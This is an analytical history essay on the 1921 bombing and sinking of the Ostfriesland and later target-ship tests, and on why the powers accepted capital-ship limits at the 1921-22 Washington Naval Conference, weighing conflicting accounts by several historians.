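The *Ostfriesland* was designed years before Jutland and joined the German fleet in 1911. She displaced about 23,000 tons, at least 10,000 tons less than the battleships the powers were building in 1921. She had several layers of hull to protect her from mines and torpedoes, and many watertight compartments. She fought at Jutland, struck a mine on the way home and was back in service about two months later. Correll and Orr both write that British guns hit her eighteen times in the battle, but this is probably a mistake. Johnson mentions only the mine, and the standard accounts of the battle record no shell hits on her.

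By July 1921 the Ostfriesland was a poor example even of her own type, anchored without crew, steam, working pumps or ammunition. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* (2019), which relies mainly on the recent history *Billy Mitchell's War with the Navy*, reports that the navy had sealed her compartments, but that souvenir hunters from the tug's crew had opened most of the watertight doors. Valves had also failed during the tow, and some coal bunkers had flooded.

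The table follows Johnson's 1921 count. In one place, his article gives the weight of the first bombs dropped on 21 July as 100 pounds, an obvious misprint for 1,000. Other accounts give 1,100 pounds.

| Date | Attackers | Weight of bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Navy and Marine Corps | 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July | Navy | 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July | Army | 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
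| 21 July | Army | 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July | Army | 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 64 | 16 |

The navy's General Board later gave 69 bombs and the same 16 hits.

Bad weather on the first day delayed the start until about noon, and low cloud forced the navy to cancel its test of armour-piercing bombs, which needed a long fall to gain speed. The army's planes arrived before the observers had left the ship. Correll says they took off nine minutes early and had to circle for 47 minutes, while Naval Gazing says they left half an hour before they were authorised to. By the end of the day, the army had dropped only part of its bomb load.

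The inspectors found that the hits had done little harm beyond a hole in the forecastle and two broken ammunition hoists. Bombs that had missed did more damage, leaving the *Ostfriesland* leaking in several places. By the next morning, water had partly filled the engine and boiler rooms. According to Johnson, she was three feet down at the stern and leaning five degrees to port, but according to Naval Gazing, she was upright with the stern low.

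On the morning of 21 July, army planes dropped 1,000-pound bombs on the Ostfriesland. Naval Gazing says the pilots ignored signals to stop after the first hit and scored two more before they let the inspectors aboard. Correll says the navy stopped the test after a single hit and sent the bombers home with nine bombs unused. Johnson counts three hits from five bombs, which fits Naval Gazing's account better. The hits had caused no vital damage, but the inspectors saw that some bulkheads were about to give way and left in a hurry. By noon the stern had sunk five feet.

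The accounts disagree most about the final attack. Correll writes that Johnson changed the rules at the last minute, limiting the army to three of its heaviest bombs. Naval Gazing says that the plan had always been for navy planes to drop three and army planes three more, and that Mitchell pushed his men in ahead of the navy. Mitchell sent a message that his men would continue until they had made their two hits, and he ordered them to aim for the water. The May agreement supports him on the number of bombs, because three might well have missed. It does not excuse ignoring the signals that morning, when inspectors were waiting to measure the effect of each hit.

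The first 2,000-pound bomb fell at 12.18. Three of the seven bombs burst close enough to damage the hull badly, and the most effective went off under the port side near the stern. Water came in through the broken hull, then through portholes and gun openings as the ship heeled. She turned over and sank at 12.40, 22 minutes after the first heavy bomb and less than ten after the sixth, which Correll thinks made her sinking inevitable. The trade journal Aviation Week (1921) reported that she sank in fourteen minutes, probably because it counted from a later bomb.

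Johnson explained why bombs that missed the ship could do damage that direct hits could not. A bomb that bursts on an open deck loses most of its force to the air, where there is least resistance. Under water or between decks the blast is confined, so it pushes against the ship. To burst between decks, a bomb had to be falling fast enough to pierce the armour. Johnson estimated that a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would reach about 500 feet a second, and that it needed a fall of 30,000 feet or more to reach its maximum of about 1,100 feet a second. The airmen bombed the *Ostfriesland* from 2,000 feet or lower. From that height their bombs could hardly have pierced her armour, but the airmen could place them beside her.

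### Evidence from an anchored ship

Mitchell's airmen had shown that bombs alone could sink a dreadnought, and Johnson said so. He quoted the report of the official observers, which listed the conditions that had favored the bombers. The ships had no crews, guns or fighter protection, and all except the *Iowa* were at anchor. A line of destroyers had guided the bombers to them, the weather had been good, and the planes had flown very low. Even so, the observers wrote, every ship attacked with live bombs had sunk "by airplanes with bombs alone." This result mattered because many people had thought it impossible.

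The trial did not show how many bombs it would take to sink a manned battleship, because the *Ostfriesland* leaked all night with nobody to pump her out or shut her doors. Naval Gazing argues that a competent crew could easily have contained the first day's damage and would most likely have survived the second attack. The first judgement is sound, but the second is a guess, because no one had tried it and three 2,000-pound bombs close to the hull might have overwhelmed a crew as well. *Bombs and Battleships* (The Press, New Zealand, 1921) reports that naval officers went further and held that the ship would have survived "practically uninjured" under war conditions, which nothing in the trial supports.

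The restrictions on the bombers did not all favour the ship. The pauses for inspection would have helped a crew, but the ship was empty and the flooding continued. Starting with small bombs delayed the sinking, but it also meant that the heavy bombs struck a hull that was already filling. Mitchell wrote in his report that none of the ships would have lasted ten minutes "in a serviceable condition" if his men had attacked as they wished. That may have been true of the destroyer, but he had no evidence that it was true of the battleship, since sixteen direct hits had not disabled her main guns. Orr relays another argument from Mitchell's side, that a ship loaded with ammunition would have suffered further explosions. Jutland showed how deadly such explosions could be, but none of the bombs had got through the armour that protected the magazines.

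Johnson's main reservation was about range. He accepted that bombers from shore could sink ships 100 to 200 miles out and would largely replace coastal forts, conceding most of Mitchell's case on coastal defence. Farther out, aircraft needed carriers. The United States had none, and the planes light enough to land on one could not lift a bomb or torpedo that would seriously damage an armoured ship. A battle fleet in the middle of the Pacific therefore had little to fear from aircraft in 1921. Johnson declined to guess how long that would last, which depended on the engineers, but he warned that a navy without a trained air force would be in serious danger against one that had it.

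### The Joint Board's verdict

The Joint Army and Navy Board, a panel of senior officers from both services, published its conclusions on 19 August. According to Correll, it called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet" and said that the aeroplane, like the submarine, the destroyer and the mine, had added to the dangers facing it but "has not made the battleship obsolete." *Battleship Supreme* (1921), a cable in the New Zealand Times, adds that the board thought the development of air services essential. The board also said, in a passage quoted by the history blog JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), that darkness, fog and bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find a fleet.

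The board's reasoning was better than its reputation. It accepted that the bombs had defeated the defences built into the ships, and its argument about weather and searching addressed something the *Ostfriesland* trial had not tested. But it had no more evidence than Mitchell about how a manned, modern ship would withstand 2,000-pound bombs, so its conclusion that the battleship was "not obsolete" meant only that nobody had proved the opposite. Bonar Law's group had reached the same position in March and used it as a reason to wait.

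General John Pershing, the army's chief of staff, was the only member to sign. Correll reads this as a deliberate show of support for the navy. Menoher, Mitchell's superior, had told reporters that the real lesson was that a bomb could sink a battleship. Mitchell's contrary report reached the newspapers in September, and Menoher, who had demanded that either he or Mitchell go, lost his post. Mitchell later told Congress that the navy "actually tried to prevent our sinking the Ostfriesland." The navy had written most of the inspections and delays into the plan that Mitchell accepted in May, though they look like obstruction if the purpose was to sink the ship.

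### The later target ships

The army got another old battleship, the *Alabama*, that September. Mitchell's men first tried smoke screens, white phosphorus and tear gas on her, and on 27 September they bombed her in the shallow water of Chesapeake Bay. Correll says she sank, but the National Archives says she did not sink completely and the government sold her for scrap. Both may be right, since a ship can settle on the bottom of a bay with much of her still above water.

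In September 1923 Mitchell's airmen bombed the *Virginia* and the *New Jersey* off Cape Hatteras. He had asked for sturdy ships with steam up and full magazines. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 4* (2020) says he got stripped hulls with little watertightness, much like his earlier targets. Correll says the *New Jersey* was only badly damaged, but the other accounts, including NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina, say that both ships sank. In a statement that he let the navy edit, Pershing hoped that nobody would treat these tests as "conclusive evidence that similar bombs would sink modern types of battleships." Orr dates this remark to 1921, but it refers to several obsolete battleships and belongs to 1923. Pershing's caution was reasonable, though by then the army had attacked four battleships of three generations, and bombs had left none of them fit to sail.

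The first test on a modern hull came in November 1924, when the navy used the *Washington*, a battleship of the latest American type. She was about three-quarters complete and had underwater protection designed for large torpedoes. She was available because the powers had agreed in the 1922 treaty to stop her construction and scrap her. The test provided the best evidence on whether bombs could sink a new battleship.

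The navy set off three charges in the water to imitate the largest bombs, and two more against the hull of the *Washington* to imitate torpedoes. Naval Gazing gives the bomb charges as 1,000 pounds each, which is about what a 2,000-pound bomb carried. The explosions flooded the outer compartments, but the inner hull held. The ship never leaned more than five degrees and survived a three-day gale with nobody pumping or making repairs. A 1,440-pound armour-piercing shell, carrying no explosive, was dropped from 4,000 feet and failed to get through the deck. The battleship *Texas* then sank the *Washington* with fourteen 14-inch shells.

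Neither the *Ostfriesland* nor the *Washington* had a crew aboard to save her, so much of the difference in the result came from the *Washington*'s design and the state of her compartments. This was strong evidence against Mitchell's claim that he could sink any battleship. The comparison was not exact, because the *Ostfriesland* had taken dozens of smaller bombs before the big ones, and the navy chose where to place the *Washington*'s charges. A bomb under the stern, where the torpedo protection ended, might have done more damage.

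The General Board relied heavily on this test in a report on aircraft and battleships to President Coolidge in early 1925. Time's *Direct Hits*, a news report of that year, summarises it. The board called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet" and argued that bombs could hurt it only by piercing its deck or exploding alongside. It held that low-flying planes could hit the deck but not pierce it, and that explosions alongside did not seriously endanger a modern hull. Planes that flew high enough to be fairly safe from gunfire would seldom hit anything. A bomb takes 28 seconds to fall 12,000 feet, during which a ship at 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet. An aiming error of half a degree puts the bomb 100 feet off. The British had dropped 114 bombs on their old battleship *Agamemnon* from 5,000 feet and above without a hit.

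The board's claim about gunfire was weak. It said that anti-aircraft guns had scored at least one hit in three-quarters of their trials, but the target was a cloth sleeve towed at 4,500 feet, which did not dodge or attack. The calculation about the falling bomb is correct, but a bomb-aimer can allow for a ship's speed if she holds her course, and a battleship turns slowly. The board also conceded that the armour-piercing shell might have gone through the *Washington*'s deck if dropped from a greater height, and said that ships needed thicker decks. It did not mention torpedoes dropped by aircraft, at least in its summary.

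### The bombing and the invitations

The diplomatic record shows that the sinking of the *Ostfriesland* in July was not a cause of the Washington conference that November.

| Date in 1921 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Chamberlain tells the Commons that the Imperial Conference is considering arms limitation talks |
| 8 July | The State Department informally asks Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference |
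| 10 July | Britain accepts orally, and Harding's statement goes to the press |
| 12 July | France and Italy reply that they would welcome an invitation. The naval funding act asks the president to invite Britain and Japan |
| 13 July | Japan welcomes talks on armaments but hesitates over Far Eastern questions |
| 20–21 July | Aircraft bomb and sink the *Ostfriesland* |
| 26 July | Japan accepts the wider agenda, with conditions |
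| 11 August | Harding sends the formal invitations |
| 19 August | The Joint Board publishes its report |
| 12 November | The conference opens |

Most of these dates come from the State Department's *List of Papers*, an index to its published correspondence. The telegram *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State* (Harvey, 1921) confirms the British acceptance, and Hansard (1921) records Chamberlain's answer. The sinking came thirteen days after Harding's first approach to the powers and eleven days after he made it public. By then all four had welcomed talks on armaments, and the only remaining reservation was Japan's, about the Far East, which was unrelated to bombing. Congress had also provided for the navy's new aviation department, the Bureau of Aeronautics, before the sinking. Orr says that Congress created it after the test, but the provision was in the act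 of 12 July.

The formal invitation followed the sinking by three weeks. Its text, in White House (1921), describes armaments as an unbearable burden on "productive labor". It also mentions controlling "new agencies of warfare" in the interest of humanity, which could cover bombing, but the phrase fits poison gas and submarine attacks on merchant ships at least as well. The State Department's index lists dozens of messages from July to November about preparing the conference, and none of its summaries mentions the trials.

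The sinking could still have affected what happened after the invitations went out. It was front-page news across the United States, and it may have made voters more willing to see battleships scrapped. Hughes did not present his proposals until November, so he and his advisers had almost four months to consider the sinking. But their official advice came from the Joint Board, which still supported the battleship. Borah, who had more reason than anyone to use the *Ostfriesland*, based his September article mainly on other arguments. In London, the sinking did not stop the October orders for the four battle cruisers.

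## Why the powers accepted capital-ship limits at Washington

President Harding opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a welcoming speech. Charles Evans Hughes, his Secretary of State, then read out a list of the capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should give up. Only eleven men had known what he would propose, according to Gamble, and the British navy had heard nothing of it.

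In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) both argued mainly from cost. Harding spoke of "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost". Hughes said that one building programme always led to another, so the competition could not be regulated and the only solution was "to end it now". He proposed that the powers abandon every capital ship they were building or planning and scrap some older ones, and that what each kept should depend in general on its existing strength. He also proposed using capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a navy, with smaller warships in proportion.

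### The offer

Hughes asked more of the United States than of the other powers. It would scrap nine new battleships, two of them already launched, and six battle cruisers. Some were 60 to 80 per cent complete, as The Spectator (1921) noted, and the country had spent more than $330 million on the fifteen ships. It would also scrap every battleship older than the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*.

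Britain would give up the four battle cruisers it had ordered a few weeks before, along with every capital ship older than the *King George V* class. Japan would drop eight ships that existed only as plans. It would also scrap the new battleship *Mutsu*, two unfinished battleships and four battle cruisers, two of which it had not yet laid down.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
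| New ships to give up | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Tonnage given up | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |

The Spectator counted 66 ships to be scrapped, not including the four British battle cruisers. Under Hughes's proposal, no country would lay down a capital ship for ten years. He left limits for France and Italy to be discussed later.

### The treaty of February 1922

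The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its preamble gives the aim as peace and a reduction in "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Later ceiling in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
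| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 |

Gamble gives 658,450 tons for Britain, which must be a slip because it does not fit his other totals. The ceilings for the three largest navies are in the ratio 5:5:3, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. Britain's extra tonnage at the start made up for its older ships.

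New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A power could replace a ship once it was twenty years old, but with a few exceptions it could not lay down a replacement before November 1931. Within six months of the treaty coming into force, each navy had to make the ships it was giving up unfit to fight, and within eighteen months it had to finish sinking them or breaking them up, though it could keep one as a target. The treaty would last until the end of 1936, and any power could end it then or later by giving two years' notice.

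The signatories also allowed for changes in technology. Article XXI required the United States to arrange another conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider "what changes, if any, in the Treaty may be necessary" to meet "possible technical and scientific developments". A power could also ask for a conference at any time if changed circumstances affected its naval defence.

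The eight-year review was sensibly timed because it let the powers decide what kind of capital ship was worth having, if any, before they paid for a new one. The treaty came into force on 17 August 1923, so the review was due from August 1931, three months before anyone could start a replacement ship. The powers met early, in London in 1930, and put off most replacements for another five years.

Because Article XXI named no particular weapon, it covered improvements to battleships as well as to torpedoes and bombs. Admirals who trusted the battleship and airmen who thought it obsolete could therefore accept it equally easily. The clause is good evidence that the governments were unsure what the next decade would bring. It also made a ten-year promise less risky, because nobody had to settle the argument about the battleship first.

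### Bargaining over the ratio and the *Mutsu*

Baron Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led Japan's delegation. His naval advisers wanted 70 per cent of the American and British tonnage, not 60. Hughes insisted on using existing strength and refused to discuss what each country needed, which he thought would lead to "endless and inconclusive discussion". In measuring existing strength, the Americans included unfinished ships in proportion to the work done, while the Japanese wanted to count only ships ready to fight. According to Gamble, American experts first put Japan at 49 per cent of American strength and later at about 58. On a ceiling of 500,000 tons, the difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 50,000 tons, or about one and a half of the largest ships the treaty allowed.

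Katō had more trouble over the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her among the unfinished ships, but the Japanese said she was complete and already with the fleet. On 1 December Katō told Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the British delegation, that she was a special difficulty because Japanese schoolchildren had given their savings to help pay for her. Katō said he personally favoured naval limits but needed help to avoid looking as if he had surrendered. He suggested that the United States agree not to fortify its Pacific islands any further.

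Balfour took the proposal to Hughes, who objected that letting Japan keep the *Mutsu* "would make a bad hole in the American proposal". The powers filled it by letting the others have new ships too. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an article by an unnamed critic of the conference, sets out the exchanges:

| | New ships kept or built | Older ships scrapped in return |
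|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) | *Settsu* (20,800 tons) |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia* (32,600 tons each) | *Delaware* and *North Dakota* (20,000 tons each) |
| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion* (91,500 tons in all) |

An earlier version of the American exchange would have saved the *Washington* instead of the *West Virginia*. The US Navy later used the *Washington* for its bombing and torpedo tests. Britain's two new ships became the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*.

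The British then argued over how large their two ships could be. They had been designing ships of well over 40,000 tons, and the Admiralty considered 45,000 the minimum for meeting modern guns, torpedoes and aircraft. It told the delegation that a well-protected ship of 35,000 tons could carry only nine 15-inch guns. Balfour asked for 45,000 tons on 13 December. Katō agreed, but Hughes refused. Balfour then won a smaller concession, which excluded fuel and some of the water a ship carried from the limit. A ship of 35,000 tons on this definition was about 37,000 by the American method. The Admiralty had been too pessimistic about the guns, as the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* went to sea in 1927 with nine 16-inch guns each.

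The delegates argued much less over the older ships, which made up most of the scrapping. The critic in Teaching American History wrote from personal knowledge that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of fifteen of the seventeen completed battleships on the American list, because the navy would be more efficient without them. He estimated that over half the tonnage the powers agreed to destroy was too old, slow or weakly armed for a modern battle line. Nearly everyone therefore doubted the value of old battleships, for reasons unrelated to submarines or aircraft.

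### The Cabinet and the admirals

If doubt about the capital ship as a type led to the agreement, we would expect someone to have expressed it while the governments were deciding. Hughes came close once, when he quoted the Russian emperor's 1898 call for a disarmament conference, which described weapons that seemed "the last word of science" but were "destined to-morrow to lose all value". The emperor, however, was writing about armaments in general, eight years before the *Dreadnought*. Hughes quoted him to introduce the history of earlier conferences, and then took capital-ship tonnage as the measure of naval strength on his own navy's advice.

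The British Admiralty had wanted limits before Hughes spoke. In early October its Board wrote that capital ships "run away with the money" and forced cuts in other parts of the navy, and that a substantial reduction should suit Britain. It proposed to limit the number of post-Jutland ships, with Britain and the United States equal and each having a 3:2 lead over Japan. The Board believed in the battleship, but it saw that Britain could gain from a limit because its rivals had more of them planned or under construction.

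British ministers could accept Hughes's cuts without losing faith in the battleship. Beatty accepted them, and on 13 November Balfour told London that he meant to accept the numbers. He said so publicly at the conference two days later. His main reservations were about submarines, cruisers and the arrangements for replacing old ships.

The Cabinet and the Admiralty disagreed over the building holiday. Beatty had already told ministers that the armament firms were short of work. After another ten years without orders, he said, the government would have to pay large subsidies to keep them in business or rebuild the industry in a rush. Hughes's schedule required Britain to lay down fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, which Beatty said it could not do. He and the Admiralty preferred to build slowly and continuously, at about two ships every three years. The Admiralty later estimated that new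 plant for armour would cost about £30 million, and subsidies for the specialised yards and factories £5 million to £6 million a year.

Lloyd George rejected this on 15 November, in a telegram that Gamble treats as important evidence. He said that the "sovereign virtue" of the holiday was the complete halt to building, and that he would sooner subsidise the firms than spoil the holiday's effect on world peace. He complained that Britain and the United States would be left with "powerful, costly, but obsolescent" battleships, and in return he wanted submarines severely limited or abolished.

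In the telegram, Lloyd George called the fleet "obsolescent", not "obsolete" as Gamble says. He was comparing the old battleships with the new ones Britain would not be building, which he thought would be safer from submarines. He also liked the building holiday because it would stop foreign powers from building superior ships that made Britain's existing fleet out of date, a danger only if battleships still had to fight each other.

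At the start of December he expressed a deeper doubt. He told Balfour that ministers could not rule out that within ten years advances in aircraft, submarines, torpedoes and shells would "render it impossible to construct an inexpugnable capital ship" (one that could not be overcome), especially at 35,000 tons. This was his clearest statement during the conference that the capital ship might have no future, and he gave it as a reason for the holiday.

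Doubts about the battleship also weakened the Admiralty's best argument. Balfour had warned that the American plan would make the three main powers start 27 capital ships within two years once the holiday ended. But if nobody could build a safe battleship by then, the powers would not need to start any and might avoid the expensive rush. Lloyd George added that Britain did not have to replace its ships as fast as the treaty allowed.

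The admirals used the same technical prospects to argue the opposite. They said that a ten-year halt would prevent improvements to the capital ship while submarines and aircraft went on improving, so that its position would "have depreciated enormously". The Admiralty therefore wanted to build, while the prime minister wanted to wait until it was clear how serious the threats would become. Rear-Admiral Richmond had given Bonar Law's committee much the same argument for waiting.

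The Cabinet held its position. On 10 December Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, cabled that Britain should definitely accept the holiday, and criticised Britain's naval experts for helping the Americans find faults in it. Beatty replied that he had read this "with the utmost amazement" and denied working against the government. A week later he estimated that the holiday and the building rush after it would cost £20 million more than gradual replacement, and add £20 million in unemployment pay. The ministers do not appear to have taken notice, and Balfour stopped arguing against the holiday.

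Gamble counts this defeat for the Admiralty among his main evidence that the Cabinet had lost faith in the battleship. But he also notes, citing the naval historian Stephen Roskill, that Winston Churchill wrote the original draft of Curzon's message. Churchill had sided with Beatty in the Bonar Law inquiry, so a minister could believe in the battleship and still want the building holiday. The Treasury had given ministers enough reason to want it. Before the conference, it had warned that the government would need new taxes to balance the budget unless it cut spending on the armed forces at once. Gradual building might cost less over fifteen years, but it would cost more in the next two.

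Lloyd George's instructions about France are better evidence of what he feared. In late November he suggested letting France and Italy have more battleships, which admirals considered decisive, if they would practically abolish their submarines or at least stop building them. Submarines had nearly starved Britain in 1917. Britain would still have had a large lead in battleships, so the concession was not very dangerous, but it is hard to imagine Beatty offering it.

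### Without a treaty

If the Cabinet had built the four battle cruisers, Britain would have had five post-Jutland ships, including the *Hood*, still far fewer than the twelve the Admiralty had forecast for the United States. Under the treaty, by Gamble's count, Britain and the United States would have three post-Jutland ships each and Japan two. Unlike the Admiralty, he includes ships of less than 40,000 tons, such as the *Colorado*.

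The treaty was very favorable to Britain by the measure Beatty himself had recommended. The navy got equality with the Americans with two new ships instead of the eight he had asked for. A prime minister who accepted all of the Admiralty's evidence should have been pleased with that part of the treaty.

The Americans gave up the most. Their ships were already under construction, and if Congress had paid to finish them, the US Navy would have had the strongest battle line in the world by the mid-1920s. By the usual account, the General Board advised Hughes to allow Britain and the United States about a million tons of capital ships each, which would have let the navy finish the 1916 programme, but Hughes did not follow this advice. Gamble points out, however, that the Harding administration had only part of the funding for the programme, so some of the tonnage Hughes gave up might never have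 been finished.

Japan could not comfortably pay for the sixteen new capital ships it planned. Gamble cites a Japanese naval historian who says that the battle fleet took a third of the national budget in 1921, while the critic in Teaching American History puts naval spending at nearly half of national revenue. The figures may measure different things, but either was a very heavy burden. Balfour warned Katō that if the conference failed, the United States would surely start a large new programme and leave Japan worse off. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō reasoned that Japan would accept limits on its fleet and the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

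### What the historians say

Gamble argues that the British Cabinet was willing to disregard the Admiralty because it no longer believed that battleships ultimately decided naval wars. As evidence, he cites the building holiday, the Cabinet's repeated calls to abolish submarines, and its refusal to limit the small ships that hunted them. He concludes, however, that this loss of faith would not have mattered without American competition for command of the sea and the British Exchequer's financial trouble.

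In *Power in the Pacific* (1976), Roger Dingman rejects the idea that the negotiators limited battleships because they thought them obsolete, concluding that "precisely the opposite was true." He thinks domestic politics did more to bring about the agreement. In his view, Lloyd George put Ireland above everything else in the summer of 1921 and used the conference to get out of naval and diplomatic problems that might have broken his coalition. Gamble replies that Dingman is right about the Admiralty but not about the civilian ministers, and that a prime minister would hardly have sacrificed the navy for political convenience unless he had already begun to doubt the battleship. But Lloyd George gave up very little that Britain was likely to build, which weakens Gamble's argument.

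An older group of historians puts finance first. Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940) was the first serious history of the conference, wrote that Britain's depressed economy could not bear the cost of even nominal equality with the United States in an open race. Their argument rests on American building power as well as debt, because British spending would probably have made Congress spend more. Gamble's calculation that Britain could have afforded four ships shows that they overstate the case, but those ships would not have won Britain a race, since the Americans could always build another four.

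In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Erik Goldstein looks beyond the Treasury to an empire at its greatest extent that was short of soldiers and money and faced unrest from Ireland to India. Curzon said in this period that Britain's aim should be "to keep what we have obtained". Britain therefore had a strong reason to settle with its two naval rivals, whatever its view of the submarine.

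Emily Goldman puts Pacific politics at the centre, arguing in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) that naval limits succeeded at Washington because the powers tied them to a settlement of their disputes in East Asia. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), likewise treats the limits more as a result of political conditions, including what voters in the democracies would support, than as a cause of them. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume, Ernest May places Kaufman among the writers who used Washington to warn against arms agreements without lasting public support.

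Much in the conference records supports this view. On 2 December Hughes made a halt to fortification in the western Pacific conditional on Japan accepting the capital-ship ratio and joining a four-power treaty that would replace its alliance with Britain. The final terms froze bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but left out Hawaii and Singapore.

The critic in Teaching American History thought Japan had come to Washington for the freeze on bases. Without a defended base at Guam, he wrote, an American battle fleet was powerless beyond about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, and Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight. He dismissed the quarrel over 60 or 70 per cent as a "cloud of dust" thrown up to hide this. He probably gave the Japanese too much credit for planning, as their naval advisers did want the higher ratio. But his argument explains why Katō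 could accept 60 per cent, and it doesn't rely on doubts about battleships, since the bases mattered only if the battle fleets they supplied did.

### The answer for each country

In Britain, doubt about the battleship's future helped to settle the length of the building holiday. The Admiralty and the Cabinet both wanted a limit on numbers because of cost and American competition, and the treaty suited the One-Power Standard very well. They disagreed about whether to stop building for ten years. Lloyd George cited the battleship's uncertain future and overruled officers who did not share his doubt. He might have done the same for the sake of the budget alone, but he would then have had a much weaker answer to Beatty's complaint that a holiday would only postpone the expense and increase it.

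Doubts about the battleship had less influence in the United States, although it gave up the most. Senior American officers still supported the battleship, and Hughes argued for limits on the grounds of cost and competition. The Senate, which had let Borah's proposal to halt construction fail in early 1921, approved the treaty in March 1922 with only one vote against. Senators could dislike paying for fifteen ships without deciding whether Mitchell was right about bombs, and the treaty still left the country with eighteen capital ships and equality with Britain.

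Katō overruled advisers who wanted a higher ratio, but neither he nor they thought the battleship was obsolete. Japan accepted the limit because of American industrial capacity, the strain on its own budget and the agreement on bases.

French delegates first asked for ten 35,000-ton ships, arguing that their country's yards had done other work during the war while rivals built warships. Hughes replied that without any agreement the American and British navies would each outnumber the French by more than six to one. Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, then accepted a limit of 175,000 tons on capital ships but rejected a similar limit on smaller craft. French naval officials valued submarines as an inexpensive way to defend the coast, so France gave up battleships it could not afford and kept the right to build submarines. Italy mainly wanted equality with France and received it.

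### Haggling over a doubted ship

The delegates' hard bargaining over a few ships supports Dingman's view. Katō delayed a general agreement in order to keep the *Mutsu*, the Americans demanded two ships in exchange for her, and Balfour spent three days in December arguing over the size of two battleships that Britain had not begun. If ministers had thought these ships would soon be useless, they could have let Japan keep the *Mutsu* without a dispute.

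The objection defeats the claim that the powers scrapped battleships because they thought them useless, but it does not rule out the milder doubt in Bonar Law's report and Lloyd George's telegrams. A minister could think that the battleship might be obsolete by 1935 and still not want to be behind in 1925. He also had to consider what other people believed. As long as Tokyo and Washington ranked navies by their newest capital ships, a British government with too few would lose influence, even if its prime minister thought the ranking out of date. Katō's difficulty over the *Mutsu* was partly with the Japanese public, who would have been just as hurt by the loss of a ship with no future.

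The exchanges over the *Mutsu* saved or created five ships totaling about 170,000 tons, in a plan that disposed of nearly 1.9 million tons. The powers gave up most of the rest without a struggle. But a government that was short of money and had no doubts about the battleship could have bargained in the same way, so this pattern of bargaining cannot prove that the powers had doubts.

Lloyd George doubted the battleship's future but still wanted Britain to build more. He told Balfour in one message that science might make a secure battleship impossible within ten years, and that he should let Japan keep the *Mutsu* in return for two new British battleships. The new ships, he wrote, would improve the fleet's relative strength and give work to the shipyards on the Clyde and the Tyne.

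## What the conference did not limit: submarines, aircraft and cruiser numbers

Hughes's plan of 12 November 1921 dealt first with capital ships, but it also proposed tonnage limits for aircraft carriers, submarines, and cruisers and destroyers. By February 1922 the five powers had accepted most of his terms for capital ships, raised his limit for carriers by more than two-thirds and dropped his other tonnage limits.

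| | Hughes's proposal, in tons | Result in February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | Britain and the United States 80,000 each, Japan 48,000 | 135,000 each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each |
| Submarines | 90,000 each, Japan 54,000 | No limit, but a separate treaty on how to use them |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 each, Japan 270,000 | No limit on numbers. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches |
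| Aircraft | None | None |

The other weapons are a useful comparison with the battleship because the same delegates, with the same budgets to protect, made all these decisions within three months. If doubt made capital ships easier to limit, weapons with better prospects should have been harder to limit, and on the whole they were. But governments could have other reasons for leaving a weapon alone, whatever anyone thought of its future. It might be impossible to count, or weaker navies might want it as a cheap way to counter stronger ones.

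### Aircraft

The American proposal, printed with the speeches of Harding and Hughes, ruled out a limit on naval aircraft from the first day because commercial types were easy to adapt for military use. The conference still asked experts from the five powers to look into it. In a report printed in Aviation Week (1922), they concluded that it was not feasible for the conference to limit how many aircraft a country could have, what the aircraft could do or how the country could use them in war. According to *Air Forces*, a Washington cable of 29 December in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, the experts wanted a wider conference to consider rules of war for aeroplanes.

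The experts' main reason for not limiting aircraft was that a country could turn civil aircraft into military ones. The Farman Goliath, which French designers had planned as a bomber in 1918, was by then carrying passengers between Paris and London, and it later served as a bomber. A limit on bombers alone would have been easy to evade, and a limit on all large aeroplanes would have held back a new industry. The experts also saw no agreed basis for sharing out aircraft among countries and no good way to enforce a limit. They made an exception for airships, which were few and very hard to hide.

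Many of these experts came from the air services and had little professional reason to want a limit. A limit was possible in principle, since in 1922 the Allies capped the speed, ceiling and load of German civil aeroplanes to stop Germany from building bombers in disguise. But Germany was a defeated country, and the Allies did not mind harming its aviation. At Washington each government would have had to accept the same harm to its own.

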